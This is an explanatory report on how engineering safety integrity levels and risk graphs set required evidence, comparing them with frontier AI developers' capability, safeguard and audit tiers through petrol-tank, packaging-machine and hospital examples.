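# Assigning assurance levels to AI deployments: lessons from safety integrity levels

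## What integrity levels are and how AI tiers resemble them

Before approving an AI system for a particular use, someone has to decide how much evidence of its safety to require. A hospital needs very little to let a language model tidy up meeting minutes but far more to let the same model recommend drug doses, and it needs a principle for deciding how much more. Safety engineers face this question with chemical plants, machinery, cars and aircraft, and they commonly answer it with integrity levels. They rate the risk and convert the rating into one of a few grades. The grade determines how dependable the protective equipment must be and how thoroughly someone must check it.

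Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish their own graded scales. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe two of these, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, as a potential analogue of integrity levels. They note that industry standards usually back integrity levels, while the AI scales rest on voluntary commitments. Explaining the other differences requires some engineering terms.

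### The basic terms

Suppose a pump fills a storage tank with petrol. If the level gauge sticks or the operator loses track of the level, the tank overflows and the petrol may catch fire. To prevent this, the owner fits a high-level trip, which consists of a second sensor near the top of the tank, a logic unit, and a valve that cuts off the inflow when the petrol reaches the sensor.

Overfilling is the *hazard*, a condition or event that can lead to harm. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same hazard carries more risk beside a housing estate than in a desert. No owner can bring the risk to zero while the tank still holds petrol, so the practical target is a *tolerable risk*. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines this as the risk that society's current values accept in a given context. This definition follows the wording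 quoted by the engineering firm NewTec. The risk that remains after all protective measures is the *residual risk*, which has to be lower than the tolerable risk.

The trip performs a *safety function*, an action a system must take to prevent or limit a specific harm. The function belongs to the whole chain from sensor to valve, because even a perfect sensor doesn't help if the valve is jammed. A wall around the tank that catches spilled petrol also reduces the harm, but engineers would not count it as a safety function in this sense because it does not respond to anything.

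The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to its standard IEC 61508 splits the specification of a safety function into two parts (IEC, 2004). The first part is what the function does, which comes from a hazard analysis. For the tank, it might read "close the inlet valve before the liquid reaches the rim". The second part is how likely the function is to work, which comes from a risk assessment. This part is the *integrity level*, a graded requirement on how dependable the function must be and how rigorously engineers must build and check it.

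Some invented numbers show what such a grade means. Suppose that without the trip the tank would overflow once in ten years, and that the owner and the regulator regard one overflow in 5,000 years as tolerable. The trip then has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most one in 500 of the occasions that call for it. This fraction, 0.002, is its *probability of failure on demand*. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each ten times stricter than the one below. Functions that work continuously, such as a control system that holds a machine at a safe speed, have a parallel scale in failures per hour. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, sets out both:

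| Level | Function that acts on rare demand: chance of failing when needed | Function in continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

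"Rare" here means no more than one demand a year. The trip, at one in 500, needs SIL 2. Analysts do not always have frequencies, and many determine the level with a risk graph, a decision tree that uses verbal ratings instead of numbers.

*Evidence depth* is the amount, rigour and independence of the evidence that someone must see before accepting the system. For a modest trip, this might be a test record and a competent review. A stricter level requires more methods, more documentation and more independence between the people who build the system and those who check it. A *safety case* organises the evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Feakins and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They stress that engineers are meant to develop the argument from the start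 of a project until the equipment is scrapped. A document written just before operation to justify what already exists does not meet this standard.

### Where integrity levels came from

Redmill, a safety consultant writing when the first edition of IEC 61508 was new, traces the idea of integrity levels to two changes in the preceding twenty years. Engineers had stopped treating systems as either safe or unsafe and had begun to see risk as a continuous scale, so somebody had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Protective equipment had also begun to use software.

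The second change matters more for AI. Valves wear out at random, and records of many similar valves give a usable failure rate. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from mistakes in the specification or design that are present from the start and stay hidden until some combination of inputs exposes them. Redmill argues that the usual arithmetic of component failure rates does not apply to these faults, and that establishing a rate by testing instead would take impracticably long. For example, a SIL 4 function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years (bottom row of the table).

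The standards use the integrity level to connect risk assessment to development. The risk assessment produces a single level, which determines the methods and management processes that developers must follow. Where nobody can measure the failure rate directly, the standards rely on the rigour of the work instead. This reflects a judgement about what careful engineering tends to produce, and Redmill says explicitly that the prescribed processes are "the result of value judgements".

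IEC published the seven parts of the first edition of IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000, according to its introductory technical report, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), and issued a second edition of all seven in 2010 (IEC, 2010). Committees in particular industries wrote their own versions. Machinery has IEC 62061, which keeps the SIL scale, and ISO 13849-1, which uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and uses automotive levels ASIL A to D, and DO-178C covers aircraft software. In the SIL, PL and ASIL scales, the highest number or last letter is the strictest.

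Integrity levels mean different things in different standards. Redmill compared IEC 61508 with two documents of the 1990s, the British motor industry's MISRA guidelines of 1994 and the UK defence standard 00-56 of 1996. IEC 61508 derives the level from the amount of risk reduction needed. MISRA derived it from how much control of the car the driver would lose, with level 4 for "uncontrollable" and level 0 for a nuisance. The guidelines described the acceptable failure rate for each level in words rather than numbers, from "extremely improbable" at level 4 to "reasonably possible" at level 0. The defence standard used the severity of the accident for the first protective function and added probability for any further ones. It also let designers build a higher level out of independent lower-level components under strict rules. Redmill reports that someone once told him, in a discussion of IEC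 61508, that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", a rule that IEC 61508 does not contain. A level has a definite meaning only within the standard that defines it, and AI developers' tiers are open to the same confusion because each company defines its own.

### Required level and achieved level

The *required level* is set by the risk, and the *achieved level* is the one the finished system is shown to meet. ISO 13849-1 uses separate symbols for them, PLr for the required level and PL for the achieved level, but in everyday use "a SIL 2 system" can mean either.

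The tank's trip needs SIL 2. Suppose the installed valve sticks one time in 20, which is SIL 1 performance. The tank will then overflow about once in 200 years, instead of the once in 5,000 years the owner had accepted. The requirement is still SIL 2, and the paperwork may still carry that label.

Redmill repeats a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, that a product does not achieve its required SIL merely because the team followed the process the standard prescribes for that SIL. Following the process produces evidence, which an assessor still has to examine. For software, this evidence raises confidence in the product but usually does not show that it meets the target failure rate. Most buyers take a supplier's quoted SIL to mean more than increased confidence, but that is probably the strongest claim available for complex software.

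One weakness of the required SIL is that analysts set it early. British law obliges owners to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even below a level that people would otherwise tolerate. But engineers learn what is practicable only when they compare designs and costs, and by then the SIL is already in the specification. Redmill saw no settled solution and called for research.

AI developers have run into the same gap between what is required and what has been achieved. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, covered cases where a model needs the "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" but the company cannot implement them immediately. Anthropic committed to reducing the risk to an acceptable level by other means until the safeguards were ready.

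### Three scales for AI

People often mix up three things an AI "level" can grade: how dangerous a model's capabilities are, how strong the safeguards around it must be, and how much confidence an outside audit provides. For the tank, these are how flammable the contents are, how dependable the trip has to be, and how closely an inspector has looked.

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds belong to the capability scale. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Anthropic's "ASL-3 protections" belong to the safeguard scale. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds in one column of a table and the company's planned responses in another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler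 and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits.

The audit scale is the easiest to misread, because a high grade can be mistaken for approval of a company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor, just as an inspector can examine a tank's safety trip thoroughly and find it useless.

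Anthropic's ASL label has been used on two of the scales, so a reader who sees "ASL-3" in an article has to work out which meaning the writer intends. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic definition under which ASL-2 refers to systems that "show early signs of dangerous capabilities". That definition grades the model, whereas "ASL-3 protections" grades the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes how the older policy paired each capability level with the mitigations it required, which helps explain how one name could be used for both.

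None of the three scales matches a SIL exactly. A required SIL is closest to the safeguard scale, since it sets how dependable the protection must be. But the same number also sets how rigorous development and checking must be, and AI has no comparable link between its scales. Barrett and colleagues write that ISO 26262 and DO-178C can define how much assurance work suits a given level of risk, but no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough.

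The scales also apply to different things. A SIL applies to a safety function in a particular installation, and Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump" because the pump's contribution to safety depends on where it is installed. A capability threshold applies to a model, and an AI Assurance Level to an audit that may cover a whole company. The hospital's model would have the same capability tier whether it was tidying minutes or recommending doses, so the hospital cannot determine from the tier alone how much evidence to demand for either use.

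### The condition that levels depend on

A level can sensibly determine what evidence is required only if different competent people would assign roughly the same one. If one analyst gives the tank's trip SIL 1 and another gives it SIL 3, the failure rates they permit differ about a hundredfold, and the amount of checking differs too. The owner's safety then depends on which analyst was available. In *From risks to requirements*, a Nordic comparison of rating methods for machinery, Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015) state as common knowledge that analysts typically get different results depending on their background. They add that requirements that are too strict lead to expensive systems, and ones that are too low lead to unsafe systems. Without agreement between analysts, a level mostly reflects who assigned it, though agreement would not prove a rating correct, since a whole profession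 can share a mistake.

The problem may well be at least as bad for AI. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The update also found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking capabilities to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frameworks that cover similar risks with different tiers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

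Even inside a single company, the rating can depend on judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company tested an upcoming model called Astra, combined the results with expert assessments, and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was applying its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra and planning to revise the framework. Basing a rating on what cannot be ruled out is cautious and perhaps right, but it leaves open how much doubt should be enough to move a model up a tier. A second panel of experts with the same test results might have set a different threshold.

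## How a hazard is turned into a required level

Every method of assigning a level begins after someone has identified a hazard and proposed a safety function to deal with it. The analyst rates a few features of the hazard as it would be without the safety function, then applies a fixed rule to the ratings to get the required level. The analyst has to leave out the safety function because almost any hazard looks mild if the protection is assumed to work.

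The methods differ in which features they use and how finely they grade them. Malm and colleagues compared standards for machinery, farm vehicles, cars and military equipment and found that all of them rate severity, using two to five levels. The standards vary more in how they handle probability. Most include how often people are exposed and whether they could escape. Some add the likelihood of the dangerous event itself, and the vehicle standards include whether a driver could keep control.

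### The ISO 13849-1 risk graph

For example, a packaging machine with a rotating blade jams about once a week, and a worker opens a guard and clears the jam by hand. If the blade starts while the worker's hand is inside, the worker may lose a finger. The proposed safety function is an interlock that cuts power to the blade whenever the guard is open.

ISO 13849-1 sets the required performance level for machinery with a risk graph that has three forks. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, gives the wording of the choices:

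- Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
- Frequency is F1 for rare or short exposure and F2 for frequent or long exposure.
- Avoidability is P1 if a person could avoid the harm under specific conditions and P2 if that is scarcely possible.

The eight combinations lead to five levels, which Malm and colleagues set out as a grid:

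| | F1, P1 | F2, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (slight injury) | a | b | b | c |
| S2 (serious injury or death) | c | d | d | e |

A lost finger is S2. Nobody can pull a hand away from a blade that starts without warning, so avoidability is P2. Weekly access seems closer to rare than to frequent, so frequency is F1, and the interlock needs PL d. If weekly access were considered frequent, the interlock would need PL e. If access were still rated F1 but the worker were expected to hear the motor in time, avoidability would be P1 and the interlock would need only PL c. If the blade could cause nothing worse than a shallow cut, severity would be S1 and the required level would drop two letters, from d to b. Throughout the grid, changing the frequency or avoidability rating moves the required level by one letter, and changing the severity rating moves it by two.

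The graph is quick to use but coarse, because each feature has only two values. A lost finger and a death get the same severity rating. Only the frequency is easy to measure, because the owner can count how often workers open the guard, but someone must still decide whether the count is high. Severity and avoidability are judgements about an accident that has usually not happened yet.

In late 2015, Malm and colleagues described a forthcoming revision with a fourth input, the probability of the hazardous event, which can lower the required level by one step, though never below PL a. The current edition (ISO, 2023) does not cover functions that act only on rare demand, such as the high-level trip on the petrol tank. The standard also does not list required levels for particular applications, so every manufacturer has to do the rating.

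### The IEC 62061 matrix

IEC 62061 also covers machinery but grades the inputs more finely. Severity runs from 1 to 4. In Aalto University's *Risk Estimation using IEC 62061*, a short guide to the method, 1 is an injury that needs first aid, 2 is a curable injury that needs medical treatment, 3 is an incurable injury such as a lost finger, and 4 is death or the loss of a hand or eyesight. The analyst then scores three aspects of probability and adds the scores together:

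| Score | Frequency of exposure | Probability of the hazardous event | Chance of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Daily or more often | Very high | Impossible |
| 4 | Less than daily, at least every two weeks | Likely | (not used) |
| 3 | Less than every two weeks, at least yearly | Possible | Rarely |
| 2 | Less than yearly | Rarely | (not used) |
| 1 | (not used) | Negligible | Probable |

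The sum selects a column in a matrix and the severity selects a row. The cell where they meet gives SIL 1, 2 or 3, or no SIL requirement.

For the packaging machine, severity scores 3 and weekly access scores 4. If the blade tends to start as soon as the jam comes loose, probability scores 5. Avoidance is impossible, so it also scores 5. The last three scores add up to 14. A worked example in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a web guide from a maker of safety equipment, has the same scores, and the matrix gives SIL 3 or PL e. The risk graph gave PL d for the same blade when weekly access counted as rare. A manufacturer may use either standard, so the choice of method can change the requirement by a level even when assessors agree about the machine.

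Only the sum matters, so an extra point for frequency cancels a missing point for probability. Avoidance has no 2 or 4, so one step on that scale counts double. With the scores in the table, the sum can take twelve values, from 4 to 15, but the matrix has only four possible results, so several sums share a result. A disagreement of one point therefore often doesn't change the result, but one that moves the sum across a boundary changes the permitted failure rate about tenfold.

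The owner can count exposures here too, and this time the scale defines what each count means. The other scores depend on verbal labels. Pilz labels the middle avoidance score "rarely", whereas the Aalto guide labels it "possible". An analyst who believes a worker would escape about half the time might choose 3 under one label and hesitate under the other. Malm and colleagues doubt that finer scales help much, since the inputs are almost always uncertain and the result can't be more accurate than they are.

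### The ISO 26262 table

The driver is often the person best placed to prevent a car accident. ISO 26262 therefore combines severity (S1 to S3) and exposure (E1 to E4) with controllability (C1 to C3), the chance that the driver or someone else at risk can still avoid the harm. The result is either an ASIL from A to D or the label QM ("quality management"), which means that the standard requires nothing beyond ordinary quality control.

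Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the full table, which has 36 cells. A simple rule generates all of them. Add the three class numbers and read off the result:

| S + E + C | 6 or less | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

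Each scale also has a class 0, for cases such as "no injuries", and a 0 on any of them gives QM.

Suppose an automatic braking system brakes hard at speed for no reason. The car behind may hit it and kill someone, so severity is S3. Most cars travel at speed on almost every drive, which meets the definition of exposure class E4. The driver can override the brakes and following cars usually keep some distance, so an analyst might choose C2, "normally controllable". The class numbers add up to 9, so the function that prevents false braking needs ASIL C. Changing C2 to C3 gives ASIL D, while lowering any one of the three original ratings by a class gives ASIL B. An analyst who rates all three one class lower, though each difference sounds small, arrives at QM and no safety requirements.

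Exposure is how often the car is in a driving situation where a braking malfunction would be dangerous. The table has no input for how often the braking system malfunctions, because that is the rate the ASIL is meant to limit.

The exposure rating depends partly on how broadly the analyst describes the situation, even though exposure looks like the most measurable of the three inputs. In the classes Khastgir and colleagues list, E1 is a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, E2 a few times a year, E3 monthly or more often, and E4 on almost every drive. "Driving at speed" is E4. "Driving at speed on a wet road with a lorry close behind" might be E2, which lowers the rating from ASIL C to ASIL A for the same car and the same fault. A careful team would add up all the narrow situations in which the fault is dangerous, but the calculation doesn't require this.

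Khastgir and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 supplies sample tables but no method for choosing the classes, so the ratings depend on the experience of the people assigning them. A companion guideline from the engineering society SAE, J2980, ties severity to collision speed and type in a single table but gives no guidance on exposure or controllability. Khastgir and colleagues also point out that a higher ASIL makes development considerably more expensive, which gives carmakers a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible ratings.

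### Where the tables keep the tolerable risk

In all three methods, the committees that filled in the table's cells had already decided how much risk is tolerable, so the analyst does not have to say. An analyst who uses the table adopts that decision, usually without seeing it.

Part of the decision can be recovered by working backwards. ISO 25119, the standard for farm and forestry machinery, has a table like the one for cars but puts numbers on the exposure classes. As Malm and colleagues reproduce them, the classes run from 0.01 to 0.1 percent of operating time, then up to 1 percent, up to 10 percent, and above 10 percent. Each class therefore represents roughly ten times the exposure of the one below it. Moving by one class of either exposure or severity changes the result by one letter, so the table treats an injury that may well be fatal as about ten times as bad as a severe injury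 that the victim will probably survive, and about a hundred times as bad as a light or moderate one. Reasonable people could choose other ratios, but an engineer can rate a tractor without noticing that the table implies any.

The same calculation shows why scores can be added. If each point stands for a factor of ten, adding points multiplies the probabilities. The tables for cars and packaging machines follow this logic only loosely. In the car table, the step from monthly exposure to exposure on every drive is much larger than the step from a few times a year to monthly, yet each raises the required level by one letter.

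Committees also draw different graphs for different industries. ISO 15998-2, for earth-moving machinery, uses a graph similar to the one in ISO 13849-1, but according to Malm and colleagues, it has an extra severity level and its results are one step lower. A hazard on an excavator can therefore get a lower level than a similar hazard on a factory machine.

IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on the reasoning behind such tools, treats the hidden quantity, the tolerable risk limit, as a parameter that depends on severity. An annex calculates the limits that the IEC 62061 matrix and the ISO 13849-1 graph imply. The report also says that other considerations can override the numerical approach "in many cases and for good reasons". A table can therefore deliberately differ from the calculated result, and the user can't tell whether a difference is deliberate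 or a drafting error.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical plants and refineries often use a method that puts the tolerable risk in plain sight. Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, starts with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a stuck gauge, and multiplies it by the probability that everything else needed for the accident also goes wrong:

*frequency of harm = initiating frequency × conditional modifiers × PFD of each independent layer*

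*required PFD of the new safety function = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency of harm without it*

The initiating frequency is measured in events per year. PFD, or probability of failure on demand, is the probability that an existing safeguard fails when it is needed. Conditional modifiers are the probabilities of other conditions that affect whether anyone gets hurt, such as a leak igniting or somebody standing nearby. The tolerable frequency comes from the company's own risk criteria and depends on how severe the harm would be.

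The earlier calculation for the petrol tank stopped at the overflow. A LOPA can carry on to a death. Suppose that the gauge sticks once in ten years (0.1 per year), and that a separate alarm would prompt an operator to stop the pump nine times out of ten, which gives that layer a PFD of 0.1. Spilled petrol ignites with probability 0.3, someone is close by with probability 0.1, and that person dies with probability 0.5. The product is:

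*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00015 deaths per year*

Without the high-level trip, the expected rate is about 0.00015 deaths a year, or one death in 6,700 years. If the company tolerates one death in a million years from this cause, the trip may fail with a probability of at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.00015, or about 0.0067. That is one failure in 150 demands, which falls in the SIL 2 band. A company with the same tank, gauge and petrol that tolerates one death in 100,000 years needs a trip that fails at most once in 15 demands, which is SIL 1.

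The formula also requires the layers to be independent. Suppose the alarm takes its reading from the gauge that sticks. The alarm then fails whenever the gauge does, so its PFD is 1 instead of 0.1. The frequency of harm rises tenfold, and the trip now needs a PFD of about 0.00067, which is SIL 3. Jahanian (2025) explains in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* that multiplying the terms is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event. Otherwise, analysts need more complex methods such as fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how individual failures combine into an accident.

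The process-industry standard offers LOPA as guidance and does not require it. ISA's *Functional Safety* (2018), the American edition of the standard's part on choosing SILs, describes LOPA, risk graphs and several matrices in annexes marked "informative".

#### A reactor from the draft standard

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft of the LOPA annex with a worked example from industry. A batch reactor makes a polymer. If it loses cooling water, the pressure rises, a plastic column may burst, and flammable vapour escapes. A team that should include an operator, a process engineer and a maintenance worker goes through the factors one by one:

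| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | 0.1 per year | One loss in 15 years, rounded up to one in 10 |
| An ignition source is present | 0.1 | Team estimate, given controls on replacing electrical equipment |
| Control system fails to shut off the steam | 0.1 | Staff recall no such failure, but the method allows no better value |
| Operator fails to act on the alarm | 0.1 | Team estimate, since an operator is always in the control room |
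| Someone is in the area | 0.1 | Team estimate, since access is restricted |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | No blockage in 15 years of annual tests |

The product is one event in ten million years, which already met the company's criterion. The team still added an automatic steam shut-off with a PFD of 0.01, because it would cost little and the reactor had a suitable pressure sensor. This lowered the estimated frequency to one event in a billion years.

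The longest record behind that figure covers 15 years. Even the relief valve, which has the best evidence in the table, has passed only about 15 tests. A valve that failed 18 percent of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of passing all of them. The value of 0.01 matches the annex's list of typical failure probabilities and must rest mostly on the wider experience behind that list. The other safeguards and modifiers are round numbers that a team of experienced people found appropriate. If one of them is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer is too, and where the new function has to close a gap, that error shifts the required level by one SIL.

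Human reliability can shift the result further. The annex lists a failure probability of 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. An analyst who decides that an emergency is stressful can therefore add nearly two levels to the requirement.

To limit overcounting, the annex accepts a safeguard as an independent layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and works at least 90 percent of the time. The safeguard must also be designed for the specific hazard, independent of the other layers, dependable, and open to regular testing. Torres-Echeverria's *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* reports a warning from another engineer, De Salis, that the numbers may still be educated guesses and give "an illusion of accuracy". De Salis also objects that LOPA leaves out common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several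 layers.

Torres-Echeverria nevertheless regards LOPA as more rigorous than a risk graph, largely because it leaves a record. A reviewer who doubts the 0.1 for the alarm can see it, challenge it and recalculate. In a risk graph, the company's tolerance for risk is built into the parameter definitions. He adds that the graphs in the IEC standards are only examples, which a company must calibrate before use.

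### MIL-STD-882E and software

LOPA requires a failure probability for every layer, but nobody has a credible one for a layer that consists of software. One conservative response, described in slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, is to set the software's failure probability to 1 in fault trees. This gives well-tested software no more credit than untested software.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) uses the usual combination of severity and probability for hardware, but not for software. It states that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", so it replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. In Smith's summary (*MIL-STD-882E*, 2012), the team starts from a known hazard, places the software in one of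 five control categories, and combines the category with the severity to get a software criticality index. The index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. The team then uses the results to reassess the risk.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: the software acts and nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
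| 2. Semi-autonomous: the software acts, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on anyone acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

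In this scheme, 1 is the strictest index, whereas SIL 1 is the least strict SIL. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability and losses of at least $1 million.

Software that only displays information can still be in a high category. A display counts as semi-autonomous if the operator must react to it immediately to prevent an accident, because if the display is wrong or late, the operator's reaction will be too.

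The inputs are judgements, but an engineer can check many of them against the design. For example, a wiring diagram shows whether a separate device can cut the power. It is harder to establish whether a person would notice the problem and act in time, and the category can depend on that judgement.

The decision about what risk is tolerable is split between the table and a named official. According to the standard, the software table "is not an assessment of risk", and acceptable risk is whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. If a team skips the required work on software with index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either fund the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. Treating missing evidence as a high risk is a sensible default when nobody knows the failure rate.

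Local authorities can change the boundaries between risk levels. The standard's general matrix, which applies when a probability is available, has four levels: high, serious, medium and low. The U.S. Air Force rules for one test complex, AEDC, merge medium and low into a single low level, and a squadron commander or director can approve risks at that level. The same hazard may therefore be labelled medium at one site and low at another.

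The standard may also change. The current version is a September 2023 update, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), and a defence working group has since considered whether to revise it, cancel it or replace it with a civilian standard.

### Why the degree of control matters for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as running code, sending messages or operating equipment. Its failure rate in a new setting is at least as hard to know in advance as that of ordinary software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so engineers can't infer its behaviour from how they built it. She recommends MIL-STD-882E as a base for AI risk assessment, but her own framework still rates probability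 alongside severity, and she describes finding that probability for AI as an open problem. The standard's software table doesn't require a probability, so for now it is the more usable part.

The hospital from the previous section shows how. Suppose that the worst outcome of a drug error is death, so the severity is catastrophic, and that the hospital uses one language model throughout:

- The model tidies up the minutes of a meeting about the car park. It has no safety impact, and the index is 5.
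- The model summarises background reading on a drug for a doctor who is not relying on it for a particular patient. It is influential, and the index is 3.
- The model recommends a dose. A doctor has to prescribe it, and a pharmacist and a separate dose-limit program both check it. This fits the redundant category, and the index is 2.
- The model sets an infusion pump directly, and an independent monitor has time to stop the pump. This is semi-autonomous, and the index is 1.

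The four uses require different work because the hospital has given the model different powers in each, and the hospital can observe and change those powers. Removing the model's access to the pump lowers the requirement immediately, without any new knowledge about the model.

The method is weaker when the software is an agent, because its categories depend on the designers knowing the software's functions, and an agent with general access to a computer chooses many of its own actions. It may summarise guidelines and later edit a prescription. The cautious solution is to rate the agent by what its permissions allow rather than by its intended task. As a complement, Khlaaf proposes an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Developers of automated vehicles already use such descriptions. For a general-purpose model, she wants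 a separate risk assessment for every intended application.

Human approval can also put an agent in too lenient a category. If the pharmacist approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them, the approval provides no protection. A second copy of the same model is not much better, because it may make the same mistake for the same reason, like the alarm that reads the stuck gauge. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from a US defence information centre, addresses this kind of problem by adding system-theoretic process analysis to the MIL-STD-882E process. Analysts list control actions that would be unsafe in a given context, work out scenarios that could lead to them, and derive requirements and test cases from those scenarios. In the hospital example, one such action is raising the dose while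 the patient's kidney results are out of date.

The severity scale causes a different difficulty, because its top category, "Catastrophic", begins at one death or $10 million. The top categories in the car standard (S3) and the machinery graph (S2) also stop at death, which is reasonable for products that seldom kill more than a few people at once. Frontier AI developers worry about accidents and attacks that could kill thousands, but these scales would rate such an event no more severe than a single fatal overdose. Anyone who borrows the tables for AI therefore has to add rows for higher severities and decide how much stricter their requirements should be.

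## What evidence each level demands

Once analysts set the level, engineers receive a target failure rate and a list of required work. At the lower levels they can often test whether the finished function meets its target, but at the strictest they usually cannot. The case for safety then depends on the required work, and specialists still dispute how much that work proves.

### What a level buys

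For a safety function that is rarely needed, the maximum allowed failure rate falls tenfold with each level, from one demand in 10 at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Each level covers a tenfold range, so a high-level trip that fails once in 110 demands and one that fails once in 900 are both SIL 2, although the first allows about eight times as many overflows.

For functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a speed controller, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, because the machine is at risk as soon as the controller fails and there is no separate demand to count. Redmill relates the two scales by taking a year as roughly 10,000 hours, so each hourly limit is the matching demand limit divided by 10,000. A SIL 2 trip that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100 allows one accident per century, or about one per million hours, which is the SIL 2 limit for continuous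 use.

Reliability targets vary widely in practice. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* cites one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at the second rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

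Keswick (2019), in *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, reports that most safety functions in non-nuclear process plants need SIL 1 or SIL 2. He treats a SIL 4 requirement as a sign that the company has set its tolerable risk badly, the analysis method is at fault, or the plant needs a safer design.

### How the work grows with the level

According to Redmill's summary, even SIL 1 requires a standard quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough verification, a record of every decision and result, and an independent assessment. Higher levels add to these requirements.

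ISO 26262 spells out the additions in tables of methods. Khastgir and colleagues reproduce one from the 2011 edition, which covers the testing of individual software units. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended" and one means "recommended":

| Test method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test: compare the unit's behaviour with its specification | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
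| Interface test: check the data that passes between units | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection: introduce an error on purpose and watch the response | + | + | + | ++ |
| Resource usage: measure memory and processor time | + | + | + | ++ |
| Back-to-back comparison: run the design model and the code on the same inputs | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The table lists every method at every level, and only the strength of the recommendation changes. The columns for ASIL A and ASIL B are identical, so the choice between those two makes no difference here. The step from B to C matters more, because it strengthens the recommendation for the back-to-back comparison, which adds considerable cost.

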